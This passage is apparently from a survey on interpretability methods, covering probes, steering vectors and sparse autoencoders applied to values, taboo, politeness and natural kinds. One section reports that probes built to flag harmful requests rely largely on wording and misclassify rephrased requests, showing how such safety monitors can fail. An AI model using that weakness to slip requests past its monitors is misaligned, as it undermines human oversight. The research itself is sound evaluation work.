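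The probes transfer, but shared vocabulary may explain part of this. GPT-4o had to use the value's name in every relevant sentence, and some of the test stories use the name too. One describes a scientist whose work was made possible "not by courage" but by an unshakeable ego. The passages about decisions probably resembled the abstract training text, because the researchers obtained them by asking each model to analyse a story from the perspective of human values. Rest and patriotism are also easy to tell apart, so a pair such as courage and recklessness would be a harder test.

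Steering the models along the probe directions changed their answers. In one story, a baker with a son in the army always adds an extra bun to soldiers' orders. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, normally answered that this had nothing to do with patriotism, but answered that it did when steered in the patriotism direction. Asked to pick a restaurant for friends with different diets, Llama 3 8B normally picked a popular place, but when steered towards equality it picked the one with plenty of vegan and kosher dishes.

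Judgments about the abstract passages, however, did not move. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors inside the model. There is a duller explanation, which their own discussion partly recognises. The models were already almost certain about the abstract passages, whereas the researchers had removed the stories about which a model was too certain. A model's probability of answering "yes" is

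p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

where z is the log-odds. If steering adds 2 to z, a probability of 50 per cent rises to 88 per cent, but one of 99.75 per cent rises only to 99.97 per cent. Steering could therefore be equally effective in both cases and still appear to do nothing to the abstract passages. A fair comparison would need abstract passages about which the model is undecided.

The steering results for stories and choices also have a weakness. The predicted answer to the questions about stories was always "yes", and for the choices, the story-writing model was instructed to make option A the one that expressed the value. A direction that only made a model more inclined to say "yes" or "A" would produce similar results. Repeating the experiment with random directions, or steering along the courage direction and asking about patriotism, would help test this explanation.

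Even if the directions are specific, they may represent a topic rather than a value. When steered towards courage, Qwen3-8B classified the story of the egotistical scientist as related to courage, with the explanation that it contrasts courage with ego. In another story, a critic praises a mediocre book to help his career. When steered towards integrity, the model classified this story as being about integrity, with the explanation that the critic might be compromising his. This answer is reasonable, but a detector built from the integrity direction would respond to both honest and dishonest critics.

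### A thousand pairs of opposites

To separate a value from its topic, researchers can compare stories in which a character shows the value with stories in which a character shows its opposite. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,036 pairs of opposites chosen for relevance to AI safety, such as compassion and cruelty, or following and breaking customs. Two language models wrote the stories in five languages and ten genres, with ten situations for each combination. This produced 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, or about 2 million in total, and cost roughly $500. The two opposing stories about each situation had the same setting and characters.

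The researchers averaged the activations over each story except its opening, then subtracted the mean for one side from the mean for the other. They used the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

With eight stories on each side, the typical vector separated new stories fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two vectors built from different sets of stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997 and the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. Two vectors built from separate halves of the full set, each with 500 stories a side, had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995.

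A simple model of noise roughly accounts for these figures. Suppose that each vector is the true direction plus random noise, and that the noise's squared length falls in proportion to the number of stories, n. The cosine between two independently built vectors is then about

1 / (1 + r/n)

where r compares the noise from a single story with the true vector, both as squared lengths. A cosine of 0.43 at n = 8 implies that r is about 10.6, and this predicts a cosine of 0.92 at n = 128, in line with the result. For n = 500 it predicts 0.98, slightly too low, perhaps because that comparison kept matching stories together and so cancelled some of the noise. At n = 8, the noise has a larger squared length than the signal. A study with a handful of examples per norm can thus report a respectable AUROC for a direction that is mostly noise.

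Some pairs needed more stories than others before their vectors settled. All six pairs in the class "Honor, Shame & Facework" were among the slowest third in every model. This class is probably the closest to politeness, since facework means protecting people's standing in front of others, including one's own. But all five pairs about leadership styles were among the fastest third, and leadership is just as social. The best simple predictor of slow settling was similar vocabulary in the stories on the two sides.

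A stable vector can still be wrong, because stories with a shared bias will produce the same biased vector every time. One check is to leave out a whole group of stories, build the vector from the rest and test it on the omitted group. The median AUROC was 0.997 to 0.999 for an omitted language, and almost as high or higher for an omitted genre or story-writing model. The language result is less impressive than it looks, because the same two models wrote the stories in every language from one definition per pair. The test therefore shows that the vector still works when the language changes, but not that Mandarin and German speakers agree on what counts as cruel.

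The directions depended more on which model wrote the stories than on the language. The vector from stories in one language typically had a cosine of about 0.95 with the vector from the other four languages, while the vectors from the two models' stories had a cosine of about 0.87. The comparison between models used more stories, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the lower cosine. Part of each vector apparently represents how a particular model writes about cruelty or compassion.

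Word counts alone also separated the two sides of the English stories, with a median AUROC of 0.986, so the near-perfect scores on stories are weak evidence that the vectors represent anything beyond vocabulary. The researchers took ten pairs, replaced the 60 most distinctive words in each with fillers such as "thing" and "place", and rebuilt the vectors in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, but the one for "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78. This is good evidence that the vectors do not depend on a few distinctive words, although the stories still contained many other clues.

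In another check, the researchers changed only a number in the user's message. When the user reported taking between 1,000 and 9,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol, certain vectors responded more strongly as the dose rose, in all three chat models. They hardly responded when the user reported walking between 1,000 and 9,000 steps. The researchers had picked these vectors for responding most strongly to doses of Tylenol and two other drugs, so the result may not hold for a typical vector.

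To test the vectors on real text, the researchers searched 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages. They took the 128 highest-scoring items from each collection for each side of each pair, and another language model judged whether the highlighted words expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each model family, and at least 1,025 of the 1,036 pairs had 16 or more. But the judge confirmed only about half of the candidates overall, and one clear phrase was enough for confirmation. The vectors are therefore useful for finding examples of a concept, but a high score does not reliably show that a given passage expresses it.

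Steering worked for almost every pair, though not cleanly. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (c), stayed on the subject (i) and read fluently (f). The steering score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any rating is zero. At the best settings the average was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma, where ratings of 1, 1 and 2 would give 1.2. Stronger pushes made the concept more obvious but the prose worse. At the highest strength, 47 per cent of Qwen's replies were repetitive when the researchers steered it towards the second concept in a pair.

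Some of the steered replies suggest that a vector represents something broader than its label. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether homework helps children, it normally gave a balanced answer. It called homework "a valuable tool" when steered towards love and "a harmful practice" when steered towards hate. Both answers fit a direction for approval and disapproval, and neither has much to do with love or hate.

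The geometry of the whole set also suggests that a value's direction is mostly a mixture of a few general contrasts, with a smaller part that is specific to the value. The largest pattern shared by the 1,036 vectors runs from good to bad and accounts for 23 to 25 per cent of their combined squared length. Five more patterns, including one for order and one for tradition, bring the share for a typical vector to about two-thirds. The vectors for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.94, although the difference between them is larger than the noise. If the specific part distinguishes taboo acts from merely bad ones, a detector could do well on most examples without it.

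### Which taboo direction?

Scherbakov and colleagues treat a pair of concepts, rather than a single concept, as the basic unit, because a label such as "calm" does not determine a direction by itself. Subtracting the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, from "calm" gives a vector that largely represents the difference between pleasant and unpleasant. Subtracting "anxious" instead gives something closer to what people mean by calm.

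A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a network represents acts with two numbers, the first for how strictly people forbid the act and the second for how much it revolts them. Taboo acts lie at (4, 3), permitted acts at (0, 0) and merely illegal acts, such as parking on a yellow line, at (4, 0). Subtracting permitted from taboo gives (4, 3), while subtracting illegal from taboo gives (0, 3). The cosine between these two vectors is

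(4 × 0 + 3 × 3) / (5 × 3) = 0.6

which is an angle of about 53 degrees. Both have a fair claim to be the taboo direction, and they disagree about new cases:

| Kind of act | Position | Score on taboo minus permitted | Score on taboo minus illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Permitted | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Merely illegal | (4, 0) | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Revolting but allowed | (0, 3) | 1.8 | 3.0 |

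A natural cut-off is halfway between the two groups that define a vector. For taboo minus permitted this is 2.5, so the detector wrongly labels bad parking as taboo. For taboo minus illegal it is 1.5, so the detector wrongly labels revolting but allowed acts as taboo. In this network, picking out taboo acts takes both numbers. This is compatible with a unified representation, which can be a low-dimensional region instead of a single direction. But a researcher who tries only one opposite will find a line and cannot tell that it is part of a plane.

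Natural kinds have the same problem. "Tiger minus lion" and "tiger minus teapot" are different directions, and Kim and colleagues sometimes contrasted stripes with dots and mesh instead of random pictures. But zoologists and chemists have agreed lists of alternatives, such as the other big cats or the other elements. There is no such list for taboo, so the choice of contrast is much more likely to vary between studies.

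Some researchers let a language model define the opposite of a concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steers towards twelve concepts, including "impolite", and has a language model write the negation of each. The negation of "impolite" could mean courteous or merely neutral, and these would probably give different directions. The study's judge also accepts any word related to the concept, so a courteous complaint about rudeness could count as impolite.

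### Places, dates and organisms

Directions for physical facts avoid some of these difficulties. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of space and time in Meta's Llama 2 models. According to *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), these representations held up under different prompts and across different types of entity, and some single neurons tracked coordinates. That paper found that dates and locations can also be recovered from the vectors that models produce for whole texts, without access to their internal layers. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) argues that historical change follows a winding path through many dimensions rather than a straight line.

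A probe for longitude predicts a number, w · a + b, and needs no opposite. Longitude is measured from Greenwich by convention, but measuring it from Paris would change only the constant b, not the direction w. Choosing a different opposite for taboo, however, rotates the direction. Longitude labels also come from measurement, whereas *BACH-V* uses labels that GPT-4o assigned to each word.

Biological taxonomies are a closer comparison because they consist of categories. Park and colleagues proposed that a model represents "bird" as the direction for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. If so, changing the representation from "bird" to "fish" leaves the "animal" part unchanged. The imaginary taboo acts have the same structure, with revulsion as a refinement of prohibition.

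Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain this geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchies. They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree of categories and subcategories. Words closer together in the tree appear together more often in text, and the excess over chance shrinks roughly exponentially with distance. In their taxonomy of organisms, each extra step cuts this excess by about 70 per cent. They prove that word vectors learned from such text separate large branches first and smaller ones later. For organisms, the main patterns divide animals from plants, then birds from fish and flowers from trees.

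Researchers found this pattern in simple word vectors for many parts of WordNet, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its next word. The theory requires only that closely related categories appear together more often than distantly related ones. Human classifications can meet that condition, just as biological ones can.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, applying one method to organisms, people, organisations, places and research topics. They classified people by occupation, so that a golfer is a kind of athlete, and organisations by type of business. For each domain, they learned a linear map from a model's activation for a member to its activation for the category above. They inverted the map to get a direction for each category and tested these directions on branches they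 had not used for training. Accuracy is how often the best-matching direction belonged to the right category. Steering success is how often a push from one category to another made the new category the more probable answer.

| Model | Organisms: accuracy | People: accuracy | Organisations: accuracy | Organisms: steering | People: steering | Organisations: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
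| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

On these figures, accuracy is higher for the social categories than for the biological ones in every model, and the social categories are easier to steer in all but one comparison. These results are not artefacts of the method, since accuracy fell below 2 per cent with shuffled labels, and random directions almost never steered Llama 3.1 8B successfully.

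The advantage of the social categories may not mean much. The organisms fall into 87 groups at the second level of their tree, compared with 35 for people and 21 for organisations, so there are more ways to misclassify them. The researchers also kept only members that the models could already classify correctly in a multiple-choice test. And the social domains differ more from each other than from the biological one. Research topics, which are also human classifications, had the worst results, with accuracy of 0.53 to 0.69 and steering success below 0.2.

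The biological directions did not always match biological classification either. In Llama 3.1 8B, they correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but at the next level they placed it among the fish instead of the mammals.

Golfers and consumer goods companies are social kinds, but calling someone a golfer neither praises nor blames them, and people seldom argue about who is one. The comparison therefore suggests that a category can depend on human conventions and still have a usable direction. It doesn't test whether the same is true of categories that are evaluative or disputed. Taboo and politeness are both, which makes it hard to choose examples and opposites for them.

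## Whether a probe reads the concept or its surface cues

Suppose somebody collects 100 polite requests and 100 rude ones, and the word "please" appears in 90 of the polite requests and 10 of the rude ones. A program that answers "polite" whenever it finds the word, and "rude" otherwise, will get 90 of each right. More generally, if "please" appears in a share p of the polite requests and a share q of the rude ones, and there are equal numbers of both, the program's accuracy is

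(p + 1 − q) / 2

Suppose a test set has 100 polite and 100 rude requests, and "please" appears in 90 of the polite ones and 10 of the rude ones. A probe that detects only "please" would score 90 per cent on this set. It would score 50 per cent, the same as guessing, if "please" were equally common in both kinds of request, and 10 per cent if the word appeared in 90 of the rude requests and 10 of the polite ones. A probe that scores 90 per cent on the original set may therefore have found politeness or only "please", and we can't tell which from that score alone.

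### What the usual safeguards catch

A control task trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. A probe with enough capacity can memorise these labels, and if it does nearly as well on them as on the real ones, its accuracy is poor evidence about the network. Control tasks can detect this memorising, but they don't detect reliance on surface cues. The "please" program, for example, passes easily because it does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

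Cue-matched pairs test more directly whether a probe detects a concept or only its surface cues. "Could you please send me the file" is polite and "Could you please stop talking" is rude, but both contain "please", so a program that only checks for that word gives the same answer to both and must get one wrong. However, researchers can match only the cues they have thought of.

Testing a probe on a new domain, such as forum posts after training on office emails, can show whether it relies on some of the other cues. This works only if a cue's link with the category changes between domains. "Please" may be a good sign of politeness in both, in which case the test would miss a probe that relies on it.

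The last safeguard is to remove the direction. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, each activation a becomes

a − (a · v)v

which has a score of zero along v. If the model can no longer tell polite requests from rude ones, and removing a random direction does no such damage, the model was using v. It may still have been using v to detect "please", in which case the model and the probe share a shortcut.

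### Harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied several such checks to probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The study used public collections of requests and seven open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each probe read the last layer's activation at the end of the request. Accuracy was at least 98 per cent when the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests.

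A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases and uses no information from inside a network, did almost as well as the probes, with most of its scores above 95 per cent. This does not prove that the probes also relied on words and phrases, but the original test could not rule it out. On two collections of harmful requests that the probes had not seen in training, their accuracy was between 0 and 43 per cent.

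The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three models had scored about 99 per cent or more on the original requests. On the rewritten ones they scored only 8 to 37 per cent, which means they wrongly flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to 83 to 100 per cent. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

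The probes therefore responded largely to phrasing and to certain words. This may be due as much to the training examples as to the method. The harmless examples came from general collections of instructions and the harmful ones from specialised test sets, so phrasing alone could separate them. A probe trained with the rewritten requests as harmless examples would have had to use something else.

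When the researchers asked the models directly whether requests were safe, the models were right at least 96 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to detect this. That is plausible, but the models were judging the original requests, which the word counter could also classify. The models' answers about the rewritten requests would be better evidence.

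### Concepts that occur together

In those collections, the link between phrasing and harm was close to perfect. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) varied the strength of such a link to see when it starts to cause problems. They used grammar rules to generate up to 382,884 sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. This let them control how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained probes and sparse autoencoders on activations from two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

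The probes tracked the right concept about equally well until the correlation reached 0.5, and then got worse. In theory, a couple of sentences in which one concept appears without the other should be enough to separate them, but in practice most methods needed more. In the opening example, the correlation between "please" and politeness is p − q, or 0.8. It would fall to 0.5 if "please" appeared in 75 per cent of the polite requests and 25 per cent of the rude ones. The threshold comes from artificial sentences with only four concepts, so it is a rough guide at best.

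Most latents in the sparse autoencoders responded to only one concept, but it took at least ten latents to capture a concept well. Steering with the best latent for one concept also changed others, even when the training data contained almost no correlation between them. The ratio of the change in the target to the total change in all the unrelated values, such as past tense or the fantasy genre, mostly averaged between 0.25 and 0.33. Each total covers seven to nine values, so a typical unrelated value moved perhaps half as much as the target.

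This weakens the case for relying on interventions alone. Steering with a politeness latent may make a model's replies more cheerful as well as more polite, and a judge who rates only politeness will not notice the added cheerfulness.

Leakage in concept bottleneck models is a related problem. These models first score human-named concepts, such as "hooked beak", and then use only those scores to make a prediction, such as a bird's species. This is meant to make predictions easy to explain, but training for accuracy can push other information into the scores. If hawks tend to get 0.93 for "hooked beak" and owls 0.97, the final step can use that difference to tell them apart, even if it has nothing to do with beaks. A score labeled "polite" could carry the topic of the request in the same way.

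### Where politeness lies

Most theories of politeness give the relation between the speakers at least as much weight as the words. The best known is by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose book on the subject appeared in 1987. It holds that requests and criticism threaten people's "face", or public standing, and it estimates the size of the threat as

W = D + P + R

where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. The larger W is, the more care the speaker should take. Positive politeness builds rapport, for example with compliments. Negative politeness reduces the imposition, with hedges and indirect wording. A speaker can also drop a hint, or say the thing baldly.

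The formula for politeness doesn't include any particular word. "Could you possibly lend me your pen, if it isn't too much trouble?" suits a stranger at a conference, but the speaker's husband might take it as a sign that something is wrong. A probe that relies on hedges would give the request the same score in both cases.

Early computational work on politeness focused on wording. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from POLLy, a system that generated polite sentences for language learners. Its developers found that people from some cultures heard its indirect requests as rude. In 2013, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues released one of the first large politeness corpora, along with a classifier based on vocabulary and syntax. Three years later, Aubakirova and Bansal got better predictions from a neural network and used visualisations to see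 which linguistic cues it relied on, an early attempt to look inside a model of politeness.

Cues still influence how researchers label examples. The scoring guide in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) counts "please" in the middle of a sentence as a sign of politeness and "Please" at the start of a command as a sign of the opposite. This improves on the program that looks for the word anywhere. But the judge must consider how a request would sound to a typical recipient, and must not infer sarcasm unless the wording makes it explicit. A probe that reads only cues could agree with such labels almost perfectly.

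### What models write

Much recent work on politeness in language models studies their output rather than their activations. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) used scenes in which someone asks for feedback on a performance, such as a talk or a piano recital. The speaker privately rates the performance from zero to three hearts and wants to be informative, kind or both. In the first experiment, models chose from eight replies, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". The correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o but only 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B. When a speaker had to be both honest and kind about a very poor performance, both people and the larger Llama 3.3 70B preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad".

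In the second experiment, people and models wrote their own replies, and human judges preferred the models' replies in 66 per cent of comparisons. But the models kept hedging when the speaker had liked the performance, whereas people hedged less and built rapport. This roughly fits the idea that the models learned the markers of politeness better than when to use them, though Zhao and Hawkins suspect the cause is training that puts avoiding harm first.

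The judges' preferences were hard to explain by wording. A text-only classifier could tell human replies from model replies with 83 per cent accuracy, but preferred replies from rejected ones with only 54 per cent. Perhaps the judges were responding to how well a reply suited the scene. They may also have been careless, as the researchers mention.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) varies the relation between speakers directly, using 576 conversations between characters of unequal status. Among people, the lower-status speaker tends to say "I" more and "we" less. The effect varied between models, and two of them, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3-Med, showed no significant difference. Pronoun use is a different measure from politeness, but the result suggests that a model may represent who is senior without this affecting how it writes.

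Mehta and colleagues studied the effect of politeness in the user's prompt. Their PLUM corpus has 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, divided equally between two polite styles, two impolite styles and bald commands. Positive impoliteness is blunt or challenging ("Seriously? You don't already know...?"), while negative impoliteness is condescending. Five models answered the prompts from a fresh start, after a polite conversation and after a rude one, which gave 22,500 answers. The score for each answer is the average of eight automatic measures, including coherence, conciseness and readability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the published scores over the five models gives these results:

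| Style of prompt | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive politeness | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Negative politeness | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Positive impoliteness | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Negative impoliteness | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Bald command | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

No style is best in all three languages. The researchers connect this with culture, for example with a Spanish taste for directness and a Hindi tradition of indirectness, but the data can't establish that connection. The scores measure the quality of the answers, not how polite anyone found the prompts. The prompts are not simply translations of each other, so the wording differs as well as the culture. The readability formula was also designed for English.

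Researchers who share a theory can still disagree about the categories. The corpus paper and Zhao and Hawkins both follow Brown and Levinson, but the corpus counts the indirect request "Could you please help me understand" as positive politeness, while Zhao and Hawkins class indirectness as negative politeness. Probes trained on conflicting labels for the same cue will find different directions.

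### What probes find inside

Fewer studies look at activations. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examined four features of Japanese in TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model, using 56 test items per feature. Japanese speakers choose verb forms called honorifics according to who is speaking to whom and about whom. Each item describes two versions of a scene, such as a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager, and offers an appropriate and an inappropriate continuation.

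A probe could tell the two versions apart with 96 per cent accuracy at the end of the prompt, compared with 64 per cent for the best random direction. No honorific had appeared by then, so the probe may have been reading the relation between the speakers, or at least the words that describe it. When Braun included the continuation, a probe was already perfect at the third of 28 layers, but Braun rightly discounts this result because the words of the two continuations were enough to separate them.

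Braun also checked whether changing the scene changed which continuation the model rated more likely. For honorifics it did in 93 per cent of items, which would be good evidence that the model uses the information. But the same table shows the model preferring the correct continuation in 55 per cent of items for one version of the scene and 34 per cent for the other. With 56 items, those figures mean the preference could have changed in at most 50 (89 per cent), so the columns can't all come from the same calculation. The honorifics result is promising but needs repeating.

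For indirect refusals, such as trailing off politely instead of saying no, the probe reached 95 per cent accuracy, but the model's preference changed in only 43 per cent of items. Braun attributes this gap to leftover differences between the prompts and to the greater length of the indirect replies. Only the prompt differences could explain the probe's accuracy, because the probe ran before the reply. The length of the replies may have distorted the behavioural test, so this case does not settle whether the model represents indirect refusal.

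In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) control better for wording. They studied informal language in Gemma 2 9B using words with both a literal and a slang sense, as in "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire", so detecting the word "fire" would not distinguish the two uses. They looked for sparse autoencoder latents that were active more often on the slang uses, and took the top 100 in each of English, Hebrew and Russian. Nine latents at one layer and ten at another were in all three lists. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 latents and the largest was 7.

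Steering with the ten shared latents made the model's writing less formal in all three languages and in six others that were not used to choose the latents. Steering with random latents did not. But most of the top latents were specific to one language. GPT-4o-mini judged the formality, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.62).

Comparing two uses of the same word does not control for other differences between those uses. "Fire", "sick" and the Russian word for "gun" all express enthusiasm in their slang senses, so some of the shared latents may represent enthusiasm. Kialy and colleagues accept that the two uses can differ in meaning and emotion, and doubt that register can ever be completely separated from them. Informality is also different from rudeness, since people can be warm in slang and insulting in formal prose.

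*From Black Box to Controller* (2026) studies politeness, using a corpus of 10,900 labelled texts to select neurons for steering and keeping a quarter of the texts for testing. A test set from the same corpus will usually contain the same cues in much the same proportions, so success on it would not show whether the neurons respond to politeness or only to its markers.

### Fool's gold and altered raccoons

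Natural kinds allow the same test, and often a cleaner one. Pyrite, or fool's gold, is a compound of iron and sulphur that is yellow and shiny like gold, while very fine gold particles in water can look red. A probe for gold should respond to a description of the red particles but not to one of pyrite. For animals, the classic test is Frank Keil's 1989 experiment. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes it, people saw a picture of a skunk and were told that it was a raccoon whose appearance surgeons had changed. They still considered it a raccoon.

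| Category | Usual cues without the category | Category without the usual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | pyrite | red water containing gold particles |
| Raccoon | a skunk altered to look like a raccoon | a raccoon altered to look like a skunk |
| Polite request | "Would you please shut up" | "Have some more cake", from a host |

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a probe study built on cases like the first two rows. The closest evidence is behavioural. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports that Musker and Pavlick tested GPT-4 on stories about artefacts, changing either proximal features, such as an object's physical structure, or distal ones, such as what its maker intended. Proximal features had more effect on how GPT-4 classified the object. That weighting is sensible for a mop, since an object that can't mop is hardly a mop whatever its maker intended, but it would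 be a mistake for a raccoon, where origin matters and appearance does not.

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extend properties from one category to another as people do. People who hear that flies have some unfamiliar property tend to think bees have it too. They are less sure if they hear that orangutans also have it, because the property then seems to have nothing to do with being an insect. GPT-4 largely matched people on the other patterns for mammals, birds and vehicles, but it did not reproduce this one, which depends on why the animals share a property as well as how alike they are. Later models may do better.

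Models that process images can also depend too much on appearance. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using videos of pouring, spreading and flattening, which change how something looks without changing its quantity. Reliance on surface cues is therefore not limited to social kinds. The directions that placed the dolphin among the fish in Llama 3.1 8B may be another example.

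There may still be a difference in what a probe has to find. To classify the raccoon correctly, it can give all the weight to the animal's origin and none to its looks. Politeness depends on whether the wording suits the relation, as in this simplified case:

| | Hedged request | Blunt request |
|---|---|---|
| To a stranger | appropriate | rude |
| To a close friend | oddly stiff | appropriate |

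A probe that detects only hedges classifies two of the four cells correctly, as does one that detects only strangers. A linear probe that uses a weighted sum of these two cues classifies at most three correctly. It can classify all four correctly only if the network has already computed whether the wording matches the relation by the layer and word that the probe reads.

A politeness probe may thus fail because the researcher applied it too early in the text. This could have happened with another of Braun's features, the choice between Japanese verbs (such as the two for "give") according to whose side the speaker takes. No probe found a direction for this feature at the end of the prompt, yet changing the scene changed the model's preferred verb in 79 per cent of items.

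## What sparse autoencoders make of a moral category

Probes and contrast vectors start from labelled examples, so they can only find categories that a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels, so it seems like the right tool for finding a single unit for taboo, if a model has one.

### From activation to dictionary and back

The study behind the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), used a standard version of the method. An encoder calculates how strongly each latent i responds to an activation x:

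f<sub>i</sub>(x) = max(0, w<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>)

The vector w<sub>i</sub> and the number b<sub>i</sub> are learned in training, and the maximum turns negative scores into zero, so a latent is either off or positive. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are on:

x̂ = b + Σ f<sub>i</sub>(x) d<sub>i</sub>

Here d<sub>i</sub> is the latent's direction, which we can take to have length 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following as small as possible on average:

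|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f<sub>i</sub>(x)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest latents for each piece of text.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active at a time, on average, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. In the largest, about 65 per cent of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

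To label a latent, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts for each of four latents fitted the label. Texts that activated a latent strongly fitted its label well, but those that activated it weakly fitted less well. For example, a latent for transit infrastructure responded to trains, ferries and wormholes, but also weakly to mechanics' instructions about which holes to put a part through.

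These ratings test whether the concept is present when the latent is on. The researchers had more trouble measuring whether the latent is on whenever the concept is present, which matters more for taboo. A latent that activated on only half of all taboos could still have a perfect set of top texts, because those texts are chosen from the ones that activate it.

### Why a latent can miss its own instances

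The training objective can produce exactly this kind of gap. Suppose that a model represents "taboo" as a direction p and "about food" as a direction c, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. A passage about a ban on eating pork then has the activation p + c. A dictionary with one entry for p and another for c rebuilds it perfectly with a strength of 1 on each, for a total of 2. A dictionary with an entry for food taboos, in the direction (p + c)/√2, needs only that one latent, at a strength of √2:

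√2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c

The reconstruction is equally good, but the total strength is 1.41 instead of 2, so training favours the combined entry. TopK training also favours it, because it takes up one of the k places instead of two.

The general latent must then stay off for food taboos, or the dictionary would count "taboo" twice. The encoder can arrange this by giving it the weights w = p − c. A passage about speaking a dead person's name has the activation p and scores 1. The passage about pork scores

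(p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

The latent's top texts will all be about taboos, so somebody will reasonably label it "taboo", even though it doesn't activate on the pork passage. The information is still in the model, because the pork passage scores 1 along p, the same as the passage about the dead person's name, and a probe along p would detect both.

The same calculation applies to a natural kind. Let p be "animal" and c be whatever distinguishes tigers from other animals. The sparsity penalty for a passage about a tiger is 2 with separate entries and 1.41 with a combined one, so the "animal" latent may not activate on tigers. If anything, the natural kind is more prone to this problem, because every tiger is an animal. Since c never occurs without p, the combined entry can replace the entry for c. Food often comes up without any taboo, as in recipes, so the dictionary has to keep both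 original entries and add a third.

| | Separate entries | With a combined entry |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and tiger: entries needed | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of a passage about a tiger | 2 | 1.41 |
| Taboo and food: entries needed | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of a passage about a food taboo | 2 | 1.41 |

The tiger case is usually called feature absorption. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives the example of a latent for women's names other than "Lily", in a dictionary that has a separate latent for "Lily". The food case is feature composition. Feature splitting is any case in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, so splitting alone doesn't show that a category is socially constructed. The saving from a combined latent grows with how often the combination appears, so a dictionary trained on English web pages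 would probably have a latent for pork and religion before one for the names of the dead.

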